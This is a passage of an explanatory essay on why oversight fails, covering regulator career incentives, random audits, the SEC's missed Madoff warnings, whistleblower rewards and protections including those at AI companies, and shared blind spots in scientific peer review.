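Many regulators later work for the companies they used to supervise, or for the law firms that defend those companies. They might go easy on a future employer, and the PCAOB official who leaked inspection plans while hoping for a job at KPMG shows that this can happen. But they might also try to impress future employers by being good at the job, which could mean being tough.

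Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 cases of misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, been tougher than their colleagues. The study found some signs of the opposite among lawyers in Washington.

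The bank study supports the same conclusion. State agencies whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because those agencies had hired more capable people. This is weak evidence about individual examiners, however, because the study compares whole states and relies on CVs that former examiners posted online.

Patent examiners behaved more as the critics would expect. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that examiners at the US Patent Office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents were of lower quality.

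These results may differ because the employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win such cases, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate that skill by winning cases for the agency. A patent examiner gains little reputation by refusing an application, while the firm that filed it benefits directly from a generous decision. If this is right, the revolving door is most dangerous where employers can benefit from leniency and outsiders cannot easily tell who did good work.

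Kwak notes that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Even honest regulators who see colleagues make this move may come to identify with the industry, whether or not they ever leave.

### Rotation and random audits

*A Tale of Repetition*, by Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee, provides evidence on rotating inspectors from Florida restaurant inspections between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. The difference was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant many times.

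Some of it arose because inspectors differ in how strict they are and in what they look for. The rest seems to come from a new inspector noticing what the last one missed. An inspector who always checks the refrigerators may overlook the drains, and a new one may do the reverse. Rotation can therefore help even when nobody is captured, as long as the inspectors have different habits. But the state did not rotate them as an experiment, and a longer list of violations does not prove that fewer customers fell ill. Together with the Chinese evidence on audit partners, this is reasonable support for changing the individual who inspects, but weaker support for changing the whole organisation.

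The evidence for audits is better. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment Benjamin Olken ran in just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken told a randomly chosen group that auditors would definitely come.

To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate what the materials and labour should have cost. Without the promise of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. The promise reduced this by about 8 percentage points. Olken also tested inviting more villagers to meetings about the project, which had little effect on average. The audits didn't stop favouritism in hiring, and more relatives of village officials got jobs on the projects.

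Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against local officials 20% more likely. The paper's model suggests that officials behaved better mainly because they feared prosecution and other penalties, and less because they feared losing elections.

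Olken's fall of 8 percentage points removed almost a third of the missing money, while the Brazilian reduction was 8% of the original level. The studies also measured different things. Olken tested the effect of making an audit certain, whereas every Brazilian municipality in the lottery already knew that auditors might come. The Brazilian comparison therefore leaves out whatever that threat had already prevented across all the municipalities.

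These experiments make random audits the best-supported remedy here, but the people audited were spending public money, not judging others. Applying the result to regulators assumes they would respond to checks in the same way. The Gujarat trial supports that assumption for outside auditors, although it tested back-checks together with other changes. Audits also work only if the auditor can recognise a bad decision. An auditor can find missing gravel by digging up a road, but no check that simple would have shown the FAA that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong.

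### Overlapping regulators and cooling-off periods

Giving a company two regulators should make capture harder, because the company would have to win over both. Before federal and state examiners began alternating, many state banks were overseen by both at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks' ratings in the two years before and after the change with those of similar banks that had only federal supervisors. After the change, the state banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Supervision seems to have become more lenient, although the alternating schedule also saved money.

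The result suggests that overlap works when the stricter regulator has a say every time. It depends on the assumption that the federal view usually prevailed when both regulators were present. It also comes from a before-and-after comparison with matched banks, which is weaker evidence than the fixed schedule provides.

Having several regulators can do harm if a company can choose between them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, after its previous regulators began looking harder at its property valuations and some of its loans. According to Kwak, the office apparently used the promise of light regulation to attract companies that would pay it fees. This is the same problem as rating shopping, except that the company chooses a government agency instead of Moody's or S&P.

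Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining a company they supervised, have much less evidence behind them. Senior federal bank examiners in the United States must usually wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Governments adopt such rules because the danger seems obvious. The patent study gives the rules some support by showing that the revolving door can cause leniency, but it doesn't show that a year's delay prevents it. An examiner can still expect a job at the bank a year later, or take one at a different bank without waiting.

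A long ban could also do harm where the prospect of a private job makes officials work harder, as it may have done for the SEC's lawyers. Agencies might find it harder to hire good staff, and the bank study suggests that less capable examiners are more lenient. Cooling-off periods are a customary precaution, but there is not yet proof that they work. Comparing officials' decisions before and after a ban is introduced, with similar officials outside the ban as a control, would be a fairer test than counting how many officials leave.

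## The Securities and Exchange Commission, Madoff and whistleblowers

Regulators can also fail without being captured by the industry they oversee. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker who also managed money for clients. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC examined or investigated his business five times without discovering the fraud, which ended only when he confessed in December 2008.

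David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, spent more than eight months investigating what had gone wrong. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff but had never properly checked whether he was trading at all.

### What the SEC heard

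Madoff claimed to use a strategy called split-strike conversion, which meant buying shares in large companies and using options, contracts to buy or sell at a set price, to limit both gains and losses. A fund run this way should still do worse when the stock market falls, but Madoff reported steady gains almost regardless of the market.

Harry Markopolos worked for a rival investment firm, which asked him to work out how Madoff produced his returns. In *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*, Markopolos recalls that four hours of analysis in February 2000 were enough to prove fraud. He sent eight pages to the SEC's Boston office that May and an expanded version in 2001. In October 2005 he sent a third version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". In it he listed about 30 warning signs, including returns that were too consistent and more options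 trading than seemed possible, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

The SEC could not pay Markopolos for his tip, because at the time it could reward tips about insider trading but not about a fraud like Madoff's. Skinner (2008) quotes Markopolos's statement that there was "no SEC reward payment due the whistle-blower" and that he was reporting Madoff because it was the right thing to do.

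Other people had reached similar conclusions. In May 2003 a respected hedge fund manager told the SEC that Madoff's returns had shown no relation to the stock market for over ten years and that nobody could reproduce them. In April 2004 SEC staff examining another investment firm came across emails in which its employees analyzed Madoff's options trading step by step. Using public information, the employees had concluded that the exchanges handled too few options for Madoff to be trading there, and that it was inconceivable that anyone would take the other side of so many private deals.

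An anonymous investor wrote to the SEC in October 2005 that they had withdrawn more than $5 million because they suspected a massive scheme. A "concerned citizen" wrote in December 2006 and again in March 2008, adding the second time that Madoff kept two sets of records. The financial publications *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* had also questioned Madoff's returns in 2001.

### Five inquiries

The earliest complaint, in 1992, was about an investment company that promised customers "100%" safe returns. The SEC suspected it was a Ponzi scheme, opened an investigation and an examination, and learned that all the money was with Madoff. The SEC made sure the customers got their money back, but never considered that Madoff might have taken it from other clients. Examiners also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks the shares each broker holds, but they got them from Madoff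 instead of asking DTC.

SEC examiners in Washington did not act on the hedge fund manager's 2003 complaint for more than six months. They started work only after another tip suggested that Madoff was front-running, which means trading just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price change. Front-running would have explained the steady returns, but that explanation assumed the trades were real. The examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulatory body, for its data on Madoff's trades, but never sent it. They later said the data would have taken too long to review.

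Examiners in New York took eight months to act on the emails found in 2004, and then looked mainly for front-running too. Madoff told them he no longer used options, so they stopped asking about options, although his claim contradicted both the emails and press reports. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15".

The New York office asked Barclays, the bank that supposedly handled Madoff's trades in London, for its records. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), Barclays replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account but had not traded through it, and that a related company dealt with another part of the bank. Nobody contacted that part of the bank. The assistant director who received the letter thought it needed no follow-up, and the examiners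 said they never saw it.

The Washington and New York teams were asking Madoff for much the same information at the same time. Neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them.

Markopolos's 2005 submission led the SEC's enforcement lawyers to investigate Madoff in 2006. They doubted Markopolos almost from the start and turned down his offers of more evidence. They spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had told their own investors enough. They asked the NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, and when it answered that he had held none, they took no further steps. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that Madoff claimed to trade with, but decided not to send it.

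### The check that nobody finished

Consultants working for the inspector general later compared Madoff's client paperwork with his firm's recorded holdings and reported trades, which the examiners had not done. The paperwork for one client, the Fairfield Sentry fund, listed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. According to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, so the claimed holding was almost 400 times the real one. Statements for two funds run by another client, Kingate, showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares on 14 March 2005. Madoff's firm had reported trading about 136,850 Oracle shares in total that day.

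The check was easier to design because the consultants knew what they were looking for. It would have been harder to do on other days, when Madoff claimed to have put all of Fairfield's money into US Treasury bills. Brokers can keep these at many institutions in several countries. Madoff might also have answered that his trades took place in Europe. For these reasons the consultants concluded only that the comparison, with further inquiry, would probably have exposed him. Kotz was more certain and told the Senate that following through on any of the outside requests would have uncovered the fraud.

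Still, a person could notice that 99.7% of the shares were missing without understanding options. Investors could not easily have made the comparison themselves, because only the SEC and a few market bodies had access to the trading data.

### Competence, deference and lost tips

Kotz found no evidence that senior officials interfered with the inquiries, or that a financial or other improper connection to Madoff influenced anyone who worked on them. An assistant director in the examinations office had dated Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz did not find that the relationship affected the examinations.

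The examiners were mostly inexperienced, and they specialised in brokers. Colleagues who specialised in investment advisers would have known to check the returns and confirm who held the assets, but nobody asked them to help. The second examination added very little protection because both teams had similar training and assumed that Madoff's trades existed.

The SEC's examiners were also deferential. They caught Madoff in several contradictions, asked him to explain them and accepted even implausible answers. The New York team thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with him. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees and was far better known than the examiners, so Kwak's theory that regulators defer to status may explain part of this. Inexperience could also have produced the same behaviour, and the inquiry's findings are not enough to separate the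 two explanations.

The examinations office also had no procedure for dealing with tips. Some examiners had never seen the complaint that led to their examination. The office blamed its small staff. That may explain the delays but not the unsent letter, since asking the NASD for data would have taken much less work than weeks of interviewing Madoff.

The SEC's failed inquiries could leave investors who relied on its apparent approval worse off than if it had never looked. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his business, which reassured some of them. Several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided not to invest.

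The consultants made 37 recommendations, and the examinations office agreed to all of them. Examiners would have to check a sample of trades with an independent source whenever somebody alleged fraud. They would have to assess each tip within 30 days and, if it deserved an examination, begin it within 60.

### Madoff's auditor

The outside auditor of Madoff's business was Friehling & Horowitz, a tiny accounting firm in the New York suburbs. Two of the complaints questioned whether the firm was independent of Madoff, but neither examination team looked into this.

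In March 2009 the SEC charged Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, and its accountant, David Friehling, with fraud. It alleged that Friehling had done almost nothing that resembled an audit and that he and his family had accounts with Madoff. He pleaded guilty that November. Other accountants would normally have reviewed the firm's work every few years, but the firm had told its professional body that it did no audits.

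This was much cruder than Andersen's relationship with Enron. Friehling hardly looked at Madoff's accounts, so he did not need to persuade himself that doubtful ones were acceptable. The SEC's examiners could have found this out by asking to see the audit files or asking who had last reviewed Friehling's firm.

### Who finds fraud

Markopolos held no official role and did not work for Madoff. People without an official role often discover frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one.

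| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| News media | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

People whose job was to look for fraud found only about 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. The version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* published in the *Journal of Finance* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) also concludes that fraud detection "takes a village".

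These shares probably understate what auditors do. When an auditor finds a false figure and the company corrects it before publication, there is no fraud to report. Fear of the SEC may also prevent some frauds. The study included only frauds that somebody eventually found, so it cannot show who would be best at finding the others. But it does show that employees reveal many frauds that the official checks have missed.

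Employees have the best information about fraud but often suffer for reporting it. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the study's finding that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The main exception was fraud against the government, where an employee can bring a qui tam lawsuit and keep part of the money recovered. The study's 2007 version found that such rewards affected who detected fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and it proposed extending them to corporate fraud in general.

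### Paying for tips

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the SEC to pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects, so a case that brings in $40 million would earn them between $4 million and $12 million. The money comes from penalties paid by offenders.

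A whistleblower does not have to be an insider, because original information includes a person's own independent analysis, so someone who did what Markopolos did could qualify today. But the SEC pays only if it collects money. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mentions a person who helped staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a lot of time, but had received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected anything. This rule works poorly for Ponzi schemes, because the money is often gone by the time they collapse.

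The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025 it did so four times for involvement and eight times for delay. Employees do not have to tell their company first, but doing so can increase the award.

The SEC's total whistleblower awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. They rose to more than $158 million, across 65 awards, in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' warnings that fewer people will come forward as a result. The totals are poor evidence for either claim because a few very large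 cases dominate them. In 2023, one person received $279 million, nearly half of that year's total.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, including about 12,000 from two people. The same two sent about 14,000 in 2024 and 7,000 in 2023, while everyone else together sent about 11,000 a year, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by roughly a third in 2025, the year awards were lowest. However, people may respond slowly to news about awards, so that year's low awards could still reduce tips later.

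Critics worry mainly that rewards attract weak tips. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025. But the bans don't affect someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award. The agency needs staff who can pick out the good reports. In 2005 it already had a detailed and correct tip about Madoff, but its staff did not recognize the tip's value, so more tips would not have helped.

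Lawsuits over fraud against the government provide better evidence on quality. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that whistleblowers filed more suits where the financial incentives were stronger. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had mostly attracted weak cases, both shares should have fallen.

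In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the SEC's programme prevents fraud. Some companies already faced a similar threat from whistleblowers under state laws, because state pension funds owned their shares. Using these companies as a comparison group, Berger and Lee found that the new programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the others. Researchers can observe only the frauds that come to light. A reward programme should expose more of them and make fraud look more common, so the true deterrent effect may be larger than the estimate.

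### Acting without a report

Paying whistleblowers does not stop an employer from retaliating against them. American law lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a manager can make someone's working life miserable in ways that are hard to prove. Promising to keep reports secret may not be enough either. If only one clerk knew about a manager's bribes and investigators arrive, the manager can guess who called them.

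*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a principal decides how often to investigate after receiving a report and how often without one. A possibly corrupt manager then threatens the employee who knows the truth. The manager can see whether an investigation happens but not what the employee told the principal, so the manager has to threaten to punish the employee whenever there is an investigation.

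Suppose that a clerk gains 2 points if investigators come after she has reported a corrupt manager. If they come after she has kept quiet, she loses 1 point, because she looks like an accomplice. The manager's punishment costs her r points. If p₁ is the chance of an investigation after a report and p₀ the chance of one without a report, she will report when

p₁ · (2 − r) > p₀ · (−1 − r)

| Chance of investigation after a report | Chance without a report | Punishment needed to silence her |
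|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | more than 2 |
| 80% | 20% | more than 3 |
| 40% | 20% | more than 5 |

If the principal investigates only after reports, the manager can keep the clerk quiet by threatening to punish her if there is an investigation. She says nothing, so no investigation comes and he never has to carry out the threat. If the principal also investigates 20% of the time without a report, she may be punished even if she says nothing, so silence protects her less. The manager then needs a harsher threat to keep her quiet, and he must carry it out a fifth of the time even though she did what he wanted. Punishing her can also hurt him, for example if he loses a good clerk.

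In the last line of the table, ignoring half of the reports makes the clerk harder to silence, because an investigation is then weaker evidence that she spoke. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the chance of an investigation if she reports to the chance if she doesn't. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest lowering that ratio until people start to complain, and then raising both chances together. Raising them from 40% and 20% to 80% and 40% would leave the clerk just as willing to report and would double the manager's risk.

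A lack of complaints also doesn't mean that nothing is wrong, since employees may be too frightened to complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study of eBay in which 99.1% of the feedback was positive. They attribute this partly to buyers and sellers fearing a bad review in return.

The policy has drawbacks. Unprompted investigations burden honest managers, and some employees make false accusations out of spite. The principal must also commit to the policy in advance and stick to it, which would be hard for a public agency. If the SEC had ignored Markopolos because of a random draw, the public would hardly have accepted that this was done to protect other informants. Investigating more often without a report is easier to defend, and random audits like those in Indonesia and Brazil already work without one. Such audits may give whistleblowers some cover, although neither study tested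 this.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested whether deniability made workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer more willing to report harassment. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so managers could not be sure that any particular worker had really complained. The researchers knew how many false complaints to expect and could subtract them from the total. Estimated reports of physical harassment rose almost fourfold, from 1.5% of workers, and reports of sexual harassment rose by a similar factor, from 1.8%. This is good evidence that deniability makes people more willing to speak, but it does not show that a regulator could run investigations in the same way.

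### Reporting channels at AI companies

Employees of AI companies can be in the clerk's position, because few outsiders see how a company tests its models before release. Existing awards cover only part of what they might report. The SEC pays for information about breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors, and releasing a dangerous product does not necessarily breach that law. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's staff agreements had discouraged employees from contacting regulators and made them give up their right to awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to report and that it had already changed its exit agreements.

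California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act offers no reward. Its protection against punishment covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The study by Dyck and colleagues suggests that this is too narrow, since people with no official duty to look for fraud uncovered many of the cases it examined. California's general labour law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law.

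In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would go further than California's law by protecting employees and contractors throughout the industry who report a substantial danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Workers whose employers retaliated could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

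On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

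The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. If Korbak's account is right, the California act might not have helped him much. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but does not list outside evaluators.

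Other employees don't know who is right, and if they believe the researchers lost their jobs because of contact with an evaluator, they may keep quiet even if that belief is wrong. Routine contact would reduce this problem. If METR regularly interviewed randomly chosen employees at every company it evaluates, a company that received a difficult question from METR would learn little about who had raised the issue.

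## Scientific peer review and the errors reviewers share

At Enron, Boeing and the SEC, some people knew or suspected something was wrong, but others overruled or ignored them. Scientific fields have made mistakes that hardly anyone noticed for years, even though experts had read and approved each paper before publication.

In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers who work on similar subjects, and they point out faults and recommend whether to publish it. Reviewers are usually anonymous and unpaid. Large AI conferences use the same process for thousands of papers at once, and committees make the decisions.

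Authors do not pay their reviewers and usually cannot pick them, so the conflict of interest is weaker than for auditors or rating agencies. Many journals do let authors suggest reviewers, and those reviewers recommend publication more often than others, although their reviews are about as good. A harder problem is that only people trained in a field can judge its work, and they may all have learned the same mistakes.

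When reviewers disagree, a paper's fate depends on who happens to read it, and an editor can see this by comparing the reviews. Shared error is harder to spot, because when all the reviewers miss the same fault, their reviews agree and the decision looks easy.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the conference that year, report the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

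The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

Those figures mean little without knowing how often two committees would disagree by chance. If each accepts a share a of the papers at random, the first will accept a paper that the second rejects with probability a(1 − a). The reverse is equally likely, so

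P(disagree) = 2a(1 − a)

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate (a) | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Actual disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Reduction compared with chance | 33% | 35% |

The committees therefore avoided only about a third of the disagreement that random decisions would have produced. (Beygelzimer and colleagues put the 2014 reduction at 31% because they round that year's acceptance rate to 25%.) Reviewing showed no sign of becoming noisier as the conference grew.

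Overall disagreement looks modest partly because both committees rejected most papers. Authors care more about the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected. Each disagreement involves one acceptance and one rejection, so in 2021 that share was 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 51%. Random decisions would have given 77%. If the conference had run its review again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. The figure for 2014 was similar, but it rests on fewer than 50 accepted papers per committee and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

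The two committees would have agreed less if they had been more selective. In 2021, one chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and they agreed on only three.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, the members answered 48% of the time that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for what it considered fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted them. Without a second committee, it would probably have published them.

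### Agreement and accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects an opinion that other reviewers share. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

where f is the part common to everyone who reads the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After correcting for generosity, f and e each accounted for about half of the variation.

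Cortes and Lawrence call f the paper's objective quality, but their model cannot show that it is. If every reviewer overrated papers that used a fashionable method, the extra points would be part of f. They acknowledge the general problem, pointing out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. They also see some value in inconsistent errors, because consistent ones would shut out the same kind of good paper every time.

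Seven years later, they compared the scores with each paper's citation count. The correlation was undetectable among accepted papers (0.05) and weak but real among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22), which suggests that reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than at ranking good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The test is not very fair to the reviewers, because all the accepted papers had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Citations also come from the same research community, which may have the same blind spots.

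Some of what reviewers score may have no right answer. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, described in Communications of the ACM, co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Planting errors in a manuscript avoids this difficulty because the experimenter knows what the reviewer should find. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The roughly 200 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. Two-thirds of these reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

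Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) got similar results in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

These averages may understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who sees that a trial assigned its patients in a biased way already has grounds to reject it, and may not list eight more faults. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had the most reason to keep looking, and they found even fewer errors. Reviewers did no better on real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

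The *BMJ* trial also tested training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-teaching package and the rest got neither. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. The advantage was no longer apparent six months later. A longer programme at the journal that Baxt had studied paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three reviews. It did not improve their work either, according to Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*

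Lack of time may be part of the reason. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* notes that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, with or without training. The errors they missed followed a pattern. They found the biased assignment of patients most often in all three papers, and were especially likely to miss problems with the context of the study.

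An extra reviewer helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer finds a third of the errors on average. If all errors are equally hard to find and reviewers miss them independently, three reviewers will together find 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. But suppose a third of the errors are easy, with an 80% chance that any one reviewer finds them, and the rest are hard, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer still finds a third on average, but three reviewers will together find only 51%, including almost all the easy errors and about a quarter of the hard ones. If nobody in the field knows how to recognise a certain error, adding reviewers does not help to catch it.

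### When a whole field is wrong

From the 1990s, for example, many depression researchers chose a gene that seemed likely to affect mood and compared people with different versions of it, often in samples of a few hundred. Hundreds of these studies passed peer review. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied genes in samples of up to 443,264 people (*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*). As a group, these genes were no more closely linked to depression than genes picked at random.

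The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because the studies met the field's usual standards. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, with studies so small that they detect only 30% of true effects. They will get 30 correct positive results and 45 false ones (5% of 900). If journals publish only the positive results, 60% of the published findings will be false even if reviewers check every calculation.

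Flexible analysis makes this worse. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that a few common choices, such as when to stop collecting data and which outcome to report, could together raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. Reviewers see only the analysis the authors chose to report. Many reviewers also made such choices in their own research and saw nothing wrong with them.

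Replications showed how many errors peer review had missed. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. A replication can also fail because of bad luck or a change in the setting, so some of the findings that did not replicate may still be true.

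Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 held up. Before the results were in, other researchers bet on which ones would, and their predictions were good. Experts could apparently still recognise a doubtful finding when asked directly whether it would replicate. Reviewers are more often asked whether a paper is new, interesting and up to the usual standard. But the bettors also knew about earlier failed replications, and most of the original reviewers did not.

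### Famous authors and welcome results

Reviewers can also share a bias toward prominent authors. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague, but varied which author's name appeared. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior author's name.

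An older and more famous experiment is less convincing. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci described resubmitting 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Three were recognised, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Inconsistent reviewing could explain this result, though many readers took it as proof of bias towards prestigious institutions. The journals rejected about 80% of all submissions, so random decisions at that rate would have turned down about seven of the nine.

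Reviewers are also less critical of results they like. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented paper, which differed only in whether the treatment worked. *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* reports that 97% of those who received the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 80% for the other version. Reviewers of the positive version also found about half as many planted errors and rated its methods section higher, although the wording was identical. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* describes a related tendency to accept results that fit a reviewer's own theories. If most people in a field hold the same theory, asking several of them to review a paper will not correct for this.

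How reviewers treat work close to their own is less clear. Danielle Li found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health favoured projects related to their own research, but were also better at judging them. The benefit of their extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. By contrast, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators at a medical school gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. These evaluators may have seen more of the flaws or disliked the competition.

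### Hiding names, hiding results

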